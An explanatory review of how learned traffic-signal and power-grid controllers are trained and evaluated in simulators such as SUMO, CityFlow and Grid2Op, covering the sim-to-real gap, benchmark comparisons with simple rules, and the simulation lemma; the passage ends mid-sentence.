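# Testing learned controllers for safety-critical infrastructure in simulators: what the evidence shows and where it stops

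## Why learned controllers are tried in simulators first

A learned controller is a control program whose decision rule is fitted by a computer to data or experience rather than written by an engineer. Researchers have built learned controllers for traffic signals, highway speed limits and power grids. They train and test most of them in simulators, which are computer models of the road or the grid, because an unproven decision on the real system can injure people or cut off a service. This raises the question of how much a controller's success in a simulator shows about how it will perform on the real system.

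Traffic signals have the fullest record. *The Real Deal* (Chen, Fang and Sadeh, 2022), a review of the obstacles to using learned signal controllers on real streets, describes the conventional methods. Fixed-time control runs a plan that engineers worked out from past traffic counts. Actuated control adds detectors and fixed logical rules, so a green light can last longer while cars keep coming. Adaptive control predicts traffic and searches for a good plan as it goes, and learned controllers are a recent branch of it.

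### One intersection

A controller might run the traffic signals at a crossing of two roads with vehicle detectors in the pavement. Every ten seconds, it would read the detectors and select which movements get a green light. Engineers call a group of compatible movements, such as the north and south through lanes, a phase.

The standard description of this kind of problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). The state $s_t$ is a numerical summary of the intersection at time $t$, usually the queue length in each lane. The action $a_t$ is the signaling decision. In 62% of the papers in a systematic review that Chen and colleagues cite, the controller picks the next phase and its duration. The intersection then moves to state $s_{t+1}$ with probability $T(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$, which accounts for everything the controller does not choose, such as which cars arrive and how quickly they pull away.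 The controller then receives a numerical reward, such as the negative of the number of waiting cars. A policy is a rule that maps each state to an action, and the aim is to find the policy that yields the most reward over time.

A made-up example shows why a controller's choices need to be judged over time. Twelve cars wait on the north-south road and three on the east-west road, which has the green. Two more cars join the north-south queue every ten seconds, no others arrive, and a green lets up to five cars through in ten seconds. If the controller keeps the east-west green, the three cars leave and 14 are waiting ten seconds later. If it switches, no cars move during the ten-second changeover and 17 are waiting. Over four ten-second steps, the number of waiting cars is 14, 16, 18 and 20 without the switch, and 17, 14, 11 and 8 with it. Switching therefore leaves more cars waiting after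 the first step but fewer after each later one.

The Q-value expresses this mathematically. It is the worth of taking action $a$ in state $s$, provided that every later decision is the best one:

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\, r + \gamma V(s') \,\big], \qquad V(s') = \max_{b} Q(s', b)$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over possible next states $s'$, weighted by probability. The first term in the bracket is the immediate reward. The second is $V(s')$, the value of the best action $b$ in the next state, multiplied by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. If $Q$ is known, the best policy is to choose the highest-valued action in each state.

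Nobody can write down the transition probabilities of a real intersection. Reinforcement learning (RL) avoids the need for them by using trial and error. The program acts, receives a reward and the new state, and adjusts its estimates, which recent systems store in a neural network. To find out that an action is bad in some state, the program generally has to try it there.

The same description fits a power grid. In *Power Grid Control with Graph-Based Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, Fabrizio and colleagues (2025) train controllers that rearrange how lines, generators and loads connect inside a substation, one substation at a time. They measure success by how long the grid runs before a blackout.

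### What it would cost to learn on the live system

Learned controllers are tried in simulators first partly because training them on a real street would be slow. *Sim2Signal* (Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for signal controllers, uses training episodes of one simulated hour. It pretrains each controller for 200 episodes and allows each adaptation method up to 300. If a controller needed 300 episodes, each had to be a peak hour, and the street offered one suitable peak hour a day, a single training run would take 300 days, or 60 weeks if only weekdays were suitable. An engineer who then found a bug in the reward would have to start again, and the traffic might have changed by then. A simulator can run the same hours as fast as the hardware allows, and in many copies at once. Real infrastructure usually exists in only one copy, as *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement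 Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) points out, so training methods that depend on hundreds or thousands of parallel environments are of little use there.

Mistakes made while training a controller on a live system would harm the public. An untrained policy starts out choosing more or less at random, and Dulac-Arnold and colleagues note that exploratory actions on a live system "do not come for free". At an intersection, the most common harm is probably delay, while crashes are rarer. *Purpose in the Machine* (Chen, Carley and colleagues, 2023) uses a simulated scenario of one busy intersection in Ingolstadt, Germany, with 1,716 vehicles. If bad timing held each of them up for one extra minute, drivers would lose about 29 hours in total. An experimenter can reduce both delays and crashes by letting the policy explore less, but then the data cover fewer situations and learning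 slows down further.

Serious failures are also too rare for a live trial to measure. *About Intersection Safety*, from the US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA), reports 4,204 deaths in 2022 in crashes that involved a signalized intersection. The *Traffic Signal Benchmarking and State of the Practice Report* (2019) estimates that the country had 327,860 signals in 2018. Together, these figures give about one death per 78 signals per year. This rate is only rough, because the years differ, deaths are not spread evenly across signals, and many of these crashes have little to do with timing. If a learned controller ran one average signal around the clock for the whole 300 days, the expected number of deaths at the ordinary rate would be about 0.01. If the controller made the intersection ten times as deadly, the expected number would be about 0.1, and the trial would still end without a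 death nine times out of ten. A trial without a death is therefore almost no evidence about the risk of death, and showing that failures are very rare takes far more failure-free hours than one site can supply.

Failures in a grid can also spread. When a line carries too much current, protective equipment disconnects it. Its power shifts to other lines, some of them far away, and these may overload and disconnect in turn. *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) describes this sequence as a large part of the risk in running a grid. Cascades can also start in other ways. On April 28, 2025, continental Spain and Portugal lost power completely after voltage rose quickly and generators disconnected one after another. *28 April 2025 Blackout*, published by the association of European transmission system operators (ENTSO-E), reports that an expert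 panel traced the event to many interacting factors, including oscillations and gaps in voltage control. A preliminary ENTSO-E timeline (2025) put the early losses at about 2,200 megawatts within 20 seconds. The panel's summary of the causes mentions no learned controller, but 20 seconds is very little time for a human supervisor to notice that an experiment has gone wrong and undo it.

A grid collapse in a simulator harms no one and damages no equipment. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) reports that naive policies frequently cause overload cascades on one large test grid. When the simulated grid collapses, the episode ends early and the next one begins.

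Even a harmless live trial makes it hard to compare controllers, because two controllers cannot run the same intersection at the same time. If one runs on Monday and the other on Tuesday, rain or a football match on one of those days can also affect the results. Experimenters can average out this noise by alternating controllers over many days or matching similar intersections, but this takes more months and exposes more people. A simulator can send the same vehicles onto the same roads at the same times for each controller. Deployment runs in Sim2Signal use a deterministic setup, so anyone who reruns one of its released policies gets exactly the same numbers.

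Live trials are still possible. Adaptive signal systems that do not use RL already run on public roads, and some learned controllers have since gone into service. The case against learning from scratch on live equipment is strong, but the case against a cautious trial of a policy trained elsewhere is much weaker.

An operator usually has logs from the existing controller, and a new controller can be trained on them without touching the system. But the existing controller never did most of the things a new policy might do. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues note that such logs may cover very little of the state space and will probably contain very few safety violations, and that a new policy's performance is harder to estimate from them the more it differs from the old policy. They also note that good simulators are rare for most real systems. Traffic and power are better off than most because they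 have simulators, even if those simulators are imperfect.

### Two jobs for one simulator

In *Purpose in the Machine*, Chen and colleagues call traffic simulators "safe sandboxes" and list two uses for them, generating experience for a program to learn from and informing decisions about real roads. These uses have quite different requirements, but they are easy to confuse because the same software serves both.

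A simulator used for training can be wrong in many respects and still produce a useful policy. Domain randomization, for example, deliberately varies the simulator's parameters to train the policy on many versions of the world, most of them inaccurate. But a simulator used as evidence for a claim has to be accurate about whatever the claim concerns, because its errors carry directly into the conclusion.

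A simulator's score is least trustworthy when the policy was also trained in that simulator. Suppose every simulated driver moves off the instant the light turns green, as in the nominal settings of Al Rafi and colleagues, where the startup delay is zero. Real drivers take a moment to start, so each change of the lights wastes less time in the simulator than on the street. A policy trained there by trial and error may therefore learn to switch too often. It will still score well in the same simulator, which leaves out the delay that the extra switching would cause on the street.

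How much such errors matter depends on what someone wants to conclude, and simulated evidence might support at least four conclusions.

The most modest claim from a simulator test is that one controller beats another. The simulator's travel times can be wrong as long as the errors are about equal for both controllers. For example, if the simulator gives average travel times of 100 and 110 seconds where the street would give 150 and 160, it still ranks the controllers correctly, even though it underestimates both times by 50 seconds.

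The same error invalidates a claim about the size of the better controller's benefit. The simulated saving is 9% but the real one is 6%, so a city that had weighed the cost of new equipment against the simulated figure would have overestimated the benefit. Published results tend to be given as percentages, which makes it easy to mistake evidence about which controller is better for evidence about how much better it is.

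A single simulated run can be enough to show that a controller has a certain fault, for example that it gives a side street too little green time whenever one detector fails. The simulator only has to find the situation. An engineer can then check whether that situation could arise on the real road, and can feed the same readings to the controller to see what it does. A simulator may therefore be excellent for finding faults even if it predicts average travel times poorly. However, a thousand simulated hours without a fault do not show that the controller has none.

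The last kind of claim, that a controller fails less often than some stated rate, is the one people responsible for safety most want, and it is the hardest to support. It requires enough simulated hours for rare failures to occur. The simulator must also produce dangerous situations about as often as they arise in the real world, including kinds that nobody thought to build into it.

### Calibration, validation and the gap

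Calibration is one of two steps engineers use to try to build trust in a simulator. They adjust its parameters until the output matches measurements of how closely drivers follow one another, how hard they brake, and how congestion forms and clears. The Texas Department of Transportation's guidance, *13.5.1 Overview*, states that default parameters do not count as calibrated, and that under 2019 federal guidelines analysts calibrate against one representative day.

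Validation checks whether the simulator is accurate enough for a stated purpose, using data that were not used for calibration. TxDOT's *13.5 Calibration* makes clear that the separate data are essential. An analyst with enough parameters to adjust can reproduce one day's queues for the wrong reasons, and testing against a different day is more likely to expose that. The purpose matters just as much, because a simulator that is accurate enough to predict average travel time may not be accurate enough to predict near-misses.

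The measurements used to check a traffic simulator come from a road under its present signals. This is a problem especially for learned controllers, which may create queues and sequences of lights that the present signals never produced, leaving the analyst with no data for comparison. Detailed validation is hard even without this problem. *Purpose in the Machine* (Chen et al.) states that it is usually not possible, for the same reasons of cost and safety that led researchers to use simulators.

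Calibration leaves a sim-to-real gap, the difference between how a policy performs in the simulator and how it performs on the real system. Al Rafi and colleagues write it as $\Delta = m_{real} - m_{sim}$ for some measure $m$. If the measure is average travel time, a policy that scores 60 seconds in simulation and 75 on the street has a gap of 15 seconds. They group the causes of the gap by the parts of the MDP. The controller may receive different observations (because a detector has failed), its actions may take effect differently (a countdown before the light changes), traffic may respond differently (slower drivers in snow), or the city may care about something the reward left out (such as emissions). Nobody has $m_{real}$ before deployment, so the gap can't be calculated in time to inform the decision to deploy.

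### The obstacles as they stood in 2022

In *The Real Deal*, a 2022 review, Chen and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, no RL signal controller had ever been deployed, although papers in the area commonly named deployment as future work. They blamed a habit of improving algorithms while neglecting the rest of the system. They mentioned the high cost of real-world data as background to explain why simulators are used, but it was not one of the four obstacles they examined.

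The first obstacle is detection. Most traffic-signal controllers took exact queue lengths or vehicle positions as given, and 67% of the papers in one systematic review named no particular source for their data. Real loop detectors wear out, and cameras do worse at night and in bad weather. The next obstacle is communication between intersections, because weak connections lose or delay messages that a coordinated policy may depend on.

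Chen and colleagues' third heading was compliance and interpretability, which covers safety and regulation. An agency needs assurance that a controller respects rules such as minimum green times, and its staff need to be able to audit the timings. A neural network with a complicated input makes that difficult. They considered these risks central to why nobody had deployed such a controller, and found little discussion of them in the research literature.

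The remaining obstacle was that real streets have a mix of users, while most simulations assumed identical cars. Of 160 papers on learned signal control, three accounted for vehicles other than private ones and one for pedestrians. In a simulator without pedestrians, a policy loses no reward for signal timings that would keep pedestrians waiting at the curb, and more runs in that simulator will not reveal the problem.

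## How SUMO, CityFlow and Grid2Op work, and what scores inside them show

Researchers train most learned traffic-signal controllers in SUMO or CityFlow, both of which are open source. The German Aerospace Center (DLR) began work on SUMO, short for Simulation of Urban Mobility, in 2000. According to SUMO's own overview, the aim was to give traffic researchers common software for testing and comparing their algorithms. CityFlow appeared in 2019, and its developers designed it for reinforcement learning from the start. Both programs are microscopic, meaning they move each vehicle separately instead of treating traffic as a fluid. For power grids, researchers usually use Grid2Op, from the French transmission operator RTE.

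### One second of simulated traffic

SUMO normally advances one second at a time. Each vehicle has a departure time and a route, which is a list of road segments. At the departure time, SUMO places the vehicle on the road if it can do so safely. It then sets all vehicles' speeds simultaneously, based on where the other vehicles were at the end of the previous second. After that, it handles lane changes one vehicle at a time, either to keep the vehicle on its route or to let it overtake.

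A vehicle drives as fast as it can within several limits. It can't exceed the speed limit or its own maximum acceleration, and it has to be able to stop for a red light and for the car ahead. The rule for the car ahead goes back to work by Stefan Krauß in the late 1990s, and both simulators use versions of it. Erdmann and Wagner (2025), in *SUMO's Interpretation of the Krauß Model*, derive it from a condition close to what people learn in driving school. Suppose the car ahead brakes to a standstill. The follower travels on for a time $\tau$ and then brakes too, at a rate $b$. The follower stops in time if

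$$v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2b} \;\le\; g + \frac{v_l^2}{2b}$$

where $v$ is the follower's speed, $v_l$ the leader's speed and $g$ the gap between them. The left side is the distance the follower needs, and the right side is the distance available, because the leader also rolls forward while braking. Solving this exactly for the highest safe speed takes a square root, which was slow on the computers of the time, so Krauß used an approximation:

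$$v_{safe} = v_l + \frac{g - v_l\tau}{\dfrac{v+v_l}{2b} + \tau}$$

For example, suppose a follower is driving at 15 m/s, 20 meters behind a leader driving at 10 m/s, with $\tau = 1$ second and $b = 4.5$ m/s², the default for passenger cars in SUMO's *Car-Following-Models* documentation. The numerator is $20 - 10 = 10$ meters, and the denominator is $25/9 + 1$, or about 3.78 seconds. The safe speed is $10 + 2.65$, or about 12.6 m/s, so the follower must slow by 2.4 m/s in the next second. In the worst case, it would have 31.1 meters in which to stop. It would need 40 meters at 15 m/s, but only 30.4 meters at 12.6 m/s.

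The exact solution gives 12.8 m/s, so the approximation introduces little error. Erdmann and Wagner think only very early versions of SUMO may have used it. The current default follows the same principle but adds up the braking distance step by step.

The vehicle then updates its speed and its position $x$:

$$\tilde v = \min(v + a\,\Delta t,\; v_{safe},\; v_{max}), \qquad v' = \tilde v - a\,\Delta t\,\varepsilon\,\xi, \qquad x' = x + v'\Delta t$$

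Here $a$ is the maximum acceleration, $\Delta t$ is the length of the step, $\xi$ is a fresh random draw between 0 and 1, and $\varepsilon$ scales its effect. Erdmann and Wagner describe this term as driver imperfection, but it can only reduce speed, so the simulated drivers sometimes go slower than they need to but never follow too closely.

The same arithmetic explains yellow lights. A car at 15 m/s needs 40 meters to stop with normal braking, so it could not stop if the light went straight from green to red when the car was 20 meters away. A three-second yellow solves the problem, because any car closer than 40 meters reaches the line within 2.7 seconds.

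### What SUMO and CityFlow leave out

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2019) kept a modified Krauß rule in *CityFlow* and simplified much of the rest. The table below combines differences listed in *Purpose in the Machine* (Chen and colleagues) and *Libsignal* (Mei, Lei and colleagues, 2023). Libsignal is a software library that runs the same controllers in both simulators.

| | SUMO | CityFlow |
|---|---|---|
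| Road users | Cars, buses, emergency vehicles, cyclists, pedestrians | Vehicles only, without these classes |
| Signals | Red, yellow and green, plus pedestrian signals | Red and green |
| Randomness | Random slowing; optional random routes and vehicle types | Only in vehicle priority |
| Lane changes | To follow the route or to overtake | To follow the route |
| Rerouting during the trip | Available | Not available |
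| Processor threads | One | Several |

Two of these entries conflict with the original description of CityFlow, in which Zhang and colleagues wrote that vehicles stop at a yellow light if possible and may change lanes when the next lane has more space. The later papers used the released software, so they probably describe more accurately the traffic a controller is trained on in CityFlow.

These omissions help CityFlow run much faster than SUMO. On a grid of 30 by 30 intersections with tens of thousands of vehicles, Zhang and colleagues measured 72 simulated seconds per second of computing with CityFlow on eight threads, compared with about three for SUMO, roughly a 25-fold speedup. At those rates, 300 training episodes that each simulate one hour would take about four hours in CityFlow and 100 hours in SUMO.

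For small networks, much of the difference in training time between CityFlow and SUMO comes from how the learning program exchanges data with the simulator. Mei and colleagues trained one type of controller at a single intersection in 41 minutes with CityFlow. SUMO took more than eight hours through its usual interface, which passes messages over a network socket, but 62 minutes through a newer one, Libsumo. But on a much larger Manhattan network of 7 by 28 intersections, they could not train any learned controller in SUMO within an acceptable time.

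To show that the simplifications do no harm, Zhang and colleagues compared average trip durations in CityFlow and SUMO and found differences of about 1% or less. Their test used 100 to 500 vehicles an hour, and the average trip lengthened only from 41 to 46 seconds over that range, so there was little congestion. Chen and colleagues later found significant differences in finer measures, and even perfect agreement would have shown only that CityFlow reproduces SUMO.

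### Why a simulator's crash count can be zero

A vehicle that never exceeds its safe speed can always stop behind the one in front. Krauß proved that if all vehicles start at safe speeds, his approximate rule keeps them safe. Erdmann and Wagner add the conditions that the time $\tau$ must be at least as long as the simulation step and that followers must not brake harder than leaders. The second condition is needed because the inequality only requires the follower to end up behind the leader. A follower that relies on stronger brakes may get too close while both cars are still moving, and hit the leader before either stops. SUMO therefore makes such a follower assume that the leader can brake just as hard.

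This makes the rule useless on its own for estimating how many crashes a signal controller will cause. Suppose one controller would cause ten times as many rear-end crashes on a real street as another because it changes the lights at awkward moments. With careful simulated drivers and long enough yellows, both are certain to score zero, so the result gives no reason to prefer either. Erdmann and Wagner call crash-freeness a "show-stopper" for modeling traffic safety.

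SUMO can produce collisions if the user configures it to, and its *Safety* documentation lists many ways to do so. The user can set $\tau$ below the step length, add errors to drivers' perception of gaps and speeds, let drivers run red lights for some time after the change, or give them a chosen probability of ignoring vehicles with right of way. The documentation also lists two signal settings that can cause collisions. A yellow that is too short for the traffic's speed forces hard braking, which can lead to rear-end collisions, and a green that lets conflicting streams go at the same time can also cause collisions.

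SUMO's default settings also make its collision count easy to misread. SUMO registers a collision when the gap between two vehicles on the same road falls below a minimum, 2.5 meters by default, even if they never touch. It then moves the rear vehicle to the next road on its route, and traffic carries on. It does not check for collisions inside intersections unless the user turns that check on, so a controller that gave green to crossing streams could cause crashes that SUMO would not count. Jakob (2021), answering a question on SUMO's user mailing list, warned that the intersection check detects crashes from overlapping shapes, so a mistake in the drawn road layout can create false ones.

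Suppose a modeler gets all of this right and has one driver in a thousand ignore cross traffic. The simulated crash rate will then depend heavily on that assumed fraction. A realistic rate requires knowing how often real drivers make each kind of mistake. Erdmann and Wagner are pessimistic about learning this for perception errors in particular, because an observer can see how a driver reacted but not what the driver misjudged. SUMO can also record near misses, such as short times to collision, but under default settings these come from the same careful drivers.

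### The training loop and its score

In Mei and colleagues' setup, an episode is one hour of traffic, and the controller makes a decision every ten seconds, or 360 per episode. After each decision, the simulator runs for ten one-second steps and returns the number of vehicles in each lane and a reward. The program adjusts the neural network at set intervals and resets the simulator at the end of each episode. After the last training episode, the controller runs once more without learning, and the program records its score.

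The controller can only choose from a list of compatible phases, so it cannot turn on two conflicting greens. It also doesn't control the yellow light. In *Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks for Traffic Signal Control* (Ault and Sharon, 2021), the environment inserts three seconds of yellow whenever the phase changes.

The usual score is average travel time, the mean time vehicles spend in the network. It makes a poor reward because it is known only when trips end, and the learner needs feedback every few seconds. Researchers therefore train controllers on a substitute, such as the number of waiting cars, hoping that shorter queues will reduce travel time.

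Average travel time can make a bad controller look good. In SUMO runs at one of the single intersections that Mei and colleagues tested, vehicles averaged 118 seconds under a learned controller called MAPG, close to the 113 seconds under a simple rule. But only 1,413 vehicles had finished their trips by the end of the hour, compared with 1,966 under the rule. Many vehicles were probably stuck, some perhaps still waiting to enter the network, and so counted for little or nothing in the average.

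Other scores have worse problems. Mei and colleagues also report an approximate delay, defined as $1 - \sum v_i/(n\,v_{max})$ for $n$ vehicles with speeds $v_i$, which cannot exceed 1. Yet at a single intersection in Cologne they list 0.44 for one learned controller and 3.15 for the simple rule, so they must have calculated the two figures on different scales. Comparing these figures directly would make the learned controller look seven times better, although its travel time was longer.

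### Learned controllers against simple rules

Ault and Sharon built their benchmark, RESCO, because several papers had claimed the best results without testing their methods against one another. They took six tasks from established SUMO models of Cologne and Ingolstadt, covering one intersection, a corridor and a downtown region in each city. They compared four learning methods on these tasks. The simplest, IDQN, trains a separate network at each intersection to estimate Q-values and does not coordinate them. FMA2C adds a layer of managers that set goals for whole areas.

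On a synthetic four-by-four street grid like the one in the original FMA2C paper, FMA2C did 44% better than IDQN. But IDQN had the lower average delay on all six city tasks, including 60 seconds against FMA2C's 90 in the Ingolstadt region. The change of scenario may not fully explain this reversal, because the methods received different sensor data in the synthetic test, and Ault and Sharon warn against using that test to rank them. They still conclude that synthetic scenarios are a poor guide to realistic ones. A third method, MPLight, uses one shared network for all intersections. It worked well where the intersections resembled each other, but in the Cologne corridor its average delay was 84 seconds, against 24 for IDQN.

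Mei and colleagues give numbers for simple baselines too. The most important is max-pressure control. For each phase, it compares the queues on the incoming lanes with the queues on the lanes those cars would enter, and gives green to the phase with the largest difference. It involves no training. These are the average travel times in seconds in SUMO, where lower is better:

| Controller | CityFlow1x1 (1 intersection) | Cologne (1) | Cologne (3) | Synthetic grid (16) |
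|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed time, better of two plans | 470.8 | 176.1 | 124.7 | 222.1 |
| Max-pressure | 113.4 | 55.2 | 74.2 | 154.1 |
| IDQN | 104.4 | 61.7 | 80.8 | 149.1 |
| PressLight | 107.9 | 62.0 | 71.0 | 152.8 |
| MPLight | 110.7 | 85.3 | 91.9 | 147.2 |
| IPPO | 123.9 | 58.4 | 78.1 | 237.5 |

How good the learned controllers look depends almost entirely on the baseline. IDQN cuts travel time by 33% to 78% compared with the fixed plans. Compared with max-pressure, it is 8% faster on the first network, 12% slower on the second, 9% slower on the third and 3% faster on the last. The fixed plans are a weak baseline because they hold every phase for the same 10 or 30 seconds, whereas an engineer would give the busier road more time.

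In Mei and colleagues' results table, max-pressure beat every learned controller they tried at the single Cologne intersection in SUMO, although five of those controllers beat max-pressure in CityFlow. The SUMO result contradicts their claim that IDQN and similar methods "outperform traditional non-RL algorithms all the time".

Some of the remaining differences are too small to trust. On the three Cologne intersections, PressLight, which learns with pressure as its reward, had a travel time about three seconds shorter than max-pressure's, but the standard deviation of PressLight's travel time was five seconds. On this evidence, learned controllers perform about as well as a good simple rule, sometimes slightly better and sometimes clearly worse.

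### Grid2Op: five minutes at a time

Grid2Op advances in five-minute steps. At each step, prepared time series specify how much power the loads draw and the generators produce. The controller can then make a change, and the program calculates how much power flows through each line. Power spreads over all available paths according to physical laws, so nobody can send it from a chosen generator to a chosen customer (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025, *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*). The program has to solve a set of nonlinear equations to find the flows.

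Next, the program compares each line's flow with its limit. Lines heat up as they carry more power, and an overheated line sags toward the ground. In the version used in *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025), a line that stays overloaded for more than two steps disconnects automatically.

A simple example shows how this can spread. Three identical lines each carry 100 megawatts into a city, and each has a limit of 120. A storm takes out one line, so the other two now carry 150 each. Unless the controller acts within about ten minutes, both will disconnect and the city will lose power. If it raises output at a power station inside the city by 80 megawatts and lowers output outside by the same amount, the two lines carry 110 each and stay connected.

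Changing the output of power stations in this way is called redispatch, and the operator has to compensate the stations' owners for it. The controller can also change the grid's topology, at almost no cost, by switching a line on or off or rearranging the connections inside a substation. In Grid2Op each substation has two busbars, the metal bars to which everything connects. If all the equipment shares one bar, the substation acts as a single junction. Dividing the equipment between both bars creates two junctions and changes the paths power takes through the grid.

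Choosing a rearrangement is difficult because the number of options roughly doubles with each piece of equipment in the substation. A substation with seven connections has 55 possible rearrangements, and one substation in the larger test grids has more than 65,000. Real switchgear also has timing limits, so Grid2Op makes the controller wait before acting on the same line again.

An episode ends early if the grid can't meet total demand or if part of it becomes cut off. Otherwise it runs for its planned length, which in RL2Grid is a month, or roughly 8,000 steps. The score is the survival rate, the fraction of the planned steps that the grid lasted.

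### How long the simulated grids survive

RTE started the Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN) competitions in 2019, and they ran until 2023. The survey by van der Sar and colleagues shows that entrants tried most of the well-known learning methods, including a version of AlphaZero, the planning system that mastered chess and Go.

Competition scores are a poor measure of progress. Every round used different time series, and Marchesini and colleagues point out that entrants chose their own inputs and cut the possible actions down to a small set, often without much explanation. Many also combined the learned policy with hand-written rules. A high ranking therefore shows that the whole controller worked on that year's data, but not how much the learning contributed.

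RL2Grid tests common learning methods on the same tasks, with and without such rules. On the smallest grid, with 14 substations, a method called PPO survived for 74% of the month on average. When Marchesini and colleagues added a rule that made the controller do nothing while every line was below 95% of its limit, survival rose to 99%. The same rule raised a Q-learning method's survival from 7% to 86%. Without the rule, the controllers apparently failed largely because they had not learned to leave a healthy grid alone.

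On grids with 36 and 118 substations, no combination kept the grid running for more than 29% of the episode, or about nine days. These were also the easiest versions of the tasks. The controllers chose from only 50 topology actions, which Marchesini and colleagues had selected by running 72 hours of simulation to see which ones kept the grid running longest. The full list for the 36-substation grid has 66,978 actions. However, each run was limited to 48 hours of computing, so longer training might do better. The main results also don't include a controller that never acts, which would show how much of the survival was due to luck rather than control.

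Another experiment penalized controllers for overloading lines, with the aim of making control safer. On the 14-substation grid, the penalized controllers overloaded lines more than the ordinary ones. Marchesini and colleagues suspect the extra requirement made the task too hard to learn.

Even a perfect survival rate would leave a long way to go to a control room. Marchesini and colleagues list several gaps:

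- Real transmission grids have hundreds to thousands of buses, the junction points of the network. The largest test grid has 118 substations.
- The data on demand and generation are realistic but synthetic.
- Operators can't connect every piece of equipment to every busbar, as the simulated controller can.
- Real operators go to great lengths to stop lines from overheating, so they would not simply wait for an automatic disconnection.

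The treatment of failures matters most for safety. A real operator must keep the grid able to run after losing any single component. In some Grid2Op tasks, a simulated opponent disconnects lines at random. A policy can survive a month of these attacks while leaving the grid dependent on one line, as long as the opponent never disconnects that line at a bad moment.

Van der Sar and colleagues say that operators must always keep lines within their thermal limits, generation and load in balance, and voltage in a safe range. RL2Grid's formal safety constraints cover overloaded lines, unmet demand and areas that become cut off, but not voltage, which rose too high in the 2025 Iberian blackout. That blackout also unfolded much too fast for five-minute steps to capture.

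Grids are also changing, so a controller trained on today's patterns of supply and demand would soon have to handle different ones. Van der Sar and colleagues cite projections that Dutch electricity use will grow by 30% between 2024 and 2033, while the share of controllable sources falls by about 40%.

### Reading a simulator score

A score may not hold even in the same simulator. In Ault and Sharon's results, which method wins depends on whether the best training episode or the last ones are counted. Their main table reports the best episode each method reached during training, averaged over five runs. For MPLight in the Ingolstadt region, this was episode 64, with a delay of 78 seconds, but training then went wrong and the delay ended above 200 seconds. By best episode, IPPO had the lowest delay in four of the six tasks, though it never settled on a stable policy in two of the six. Over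 the last ten episodes, IDQN was ahead in five tasks.

In the sample code that Mei and colleagues print, the test run resets the same environment used for training, and each task comes with a prerecorded flow of vehicles. The score therefore measures how well the policy handles an hour of traffic it has already trained on many times. The policy might do just as well on a rainy Friday or after a stadium empties, but no one can tell without testing it on that traffic. Such tests would be easy to add, since a simulator can generate as many different hours of traffic as the experimenter likes.

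An experimenter can avoid both problems by fixing the choice of policy in advance, testing it on new traffic, repeating the training several times and including max-pressure in the comparison. The results are then good evidence that one controller keeps traffic moving better than another with these simulated drivers on this road layout. They don't show how large the real benefit would be, and the ranking could change if drivers behaved differently. The simulated drivers' built-in caution determines the number of crashes, whichever controller is used.

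A bad score deserves more weight than a good one, because the learned controller has trained for hundreds of simulated hours with the simulator's drivers and max-pressure has not trained at all. If the learned controller still does worse than max-pressure in the simulator, a city has little reason to expect it to do better on real streets.

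## What theory says about inferring real performance from a model

A simulator is always slightly wrong, so the scores it produces are too. Reinforcement learning theorists have worked out how far small errors in a model can throw off a policy's score. Their basic result is the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh (2002) proved in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* and others later simplified.

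### The simulation lemma

Suppose a fixed policy $\pi$ runs both on the real system and in a model with the same states and actions, and rewards lie between 0 and $R_{max}$. The reward error $\varepsilon_R$ is the model's largest error in expected reward in any state. The transition error $\varepsilon_P$ is the largest sum, in any state, of the absolute differences between the real and modeled probabilities of each possible next state. For example, if the model gives a queue a 50% chance of clearing in the next ten seconds and the real chance is 49.5%, the probabilities of clearing and of not clearing are each off by 0.005, so the error for that state is 0.01.

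Let $V^\pi(s)$ be the total discounted reward that the policy earns on the real system from state $s$, and $\hat V^\pi(s)$ the same total in the model. The lemma states that

$$|V^\pi(s) - \hat V^\pi(s)| \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon_P R_{max}}{2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give a short proof. The value of a state is the immediate reward plus $\gamma$ times the average value of the next state. Call the largest gap between real and modeled values $D$. The immediate reward contributes at most $\varepsilon_R$ to it. The wrong probabilities matter most if they move weight from the best possible next state, worth $R_{max}/(1-\gamma)$, to one worth nothing. Since the model misplaces at most $\varepsilon_P/2$ of the probability, this changes the average by at most $\varepsilon_P R_{max}/(2(1-\gamma))$.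 The model may also misjudge the next state's own value, by up to $D$. Therefore

$$D \;\le\; \varepsilon_R + \frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon_P R_{max}}{2(1-\gamma)} + \gamma D$$

and moving $\gamma D$ to the left and dividing by $1-\gamma$ gives the lemma.

Suppose $\gamma = 0.99$, $\varepsilon_P = 0.01$, $\varepsilon_R = 0$ and $R_{max} = 1$. The highest possible value is $1/(1-0.99) = 100$. The transition error adds at most $0.99 \times 0.01 \times 50 = 0.495$ to the error per step, and dividing by $1-\gamma = 0.01$ gives a bound of 49.5. So even if the model places 99.5% of the probability correctly at every step, the lemma only guarantees that its score is within 49.5 of the true value, which is about half the highest possible value.

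The bound depends heavily on how many future steps count toward the score, which is roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$. With the same errors, lowering $\gamma$ from 0.99 to 0.9 reduces the bound from 49.5% of the scale to 4.5%, or 0.45 on a scale of 10. For a signal controller that decides every ten seconds, this shortens the period that counts from 100 steps, or about 17 minutes, to ten steps, or less than two minutes.

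### How small errors add up

An example from Lobel and Parr's proof translates easily to a power grid. Suppose the controller earns a reward of 1 for each step the grid is running. In the simulator the grid never collapses, but the real grid has a 0.5% chance of collapsing at each step and stays down once it does. The transition error is 0.01, as before. The policy's value is 100 in the simulator but about 67 on the real grid.

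The simulator and the real grid behave almost identically over any single step. But a collapse is permanent, so the real grid has only a 61% chance of still running after 100 steps. Over a month of 8,000 five-minute steps, like those in RL2Grid, the simulator would predict certain survival, while the real grid would almost certainly collapse.

The gap of 33 in this example is the largest that these errors can cause. Lobel and Parr prove a sharper bound that equals it exactly:

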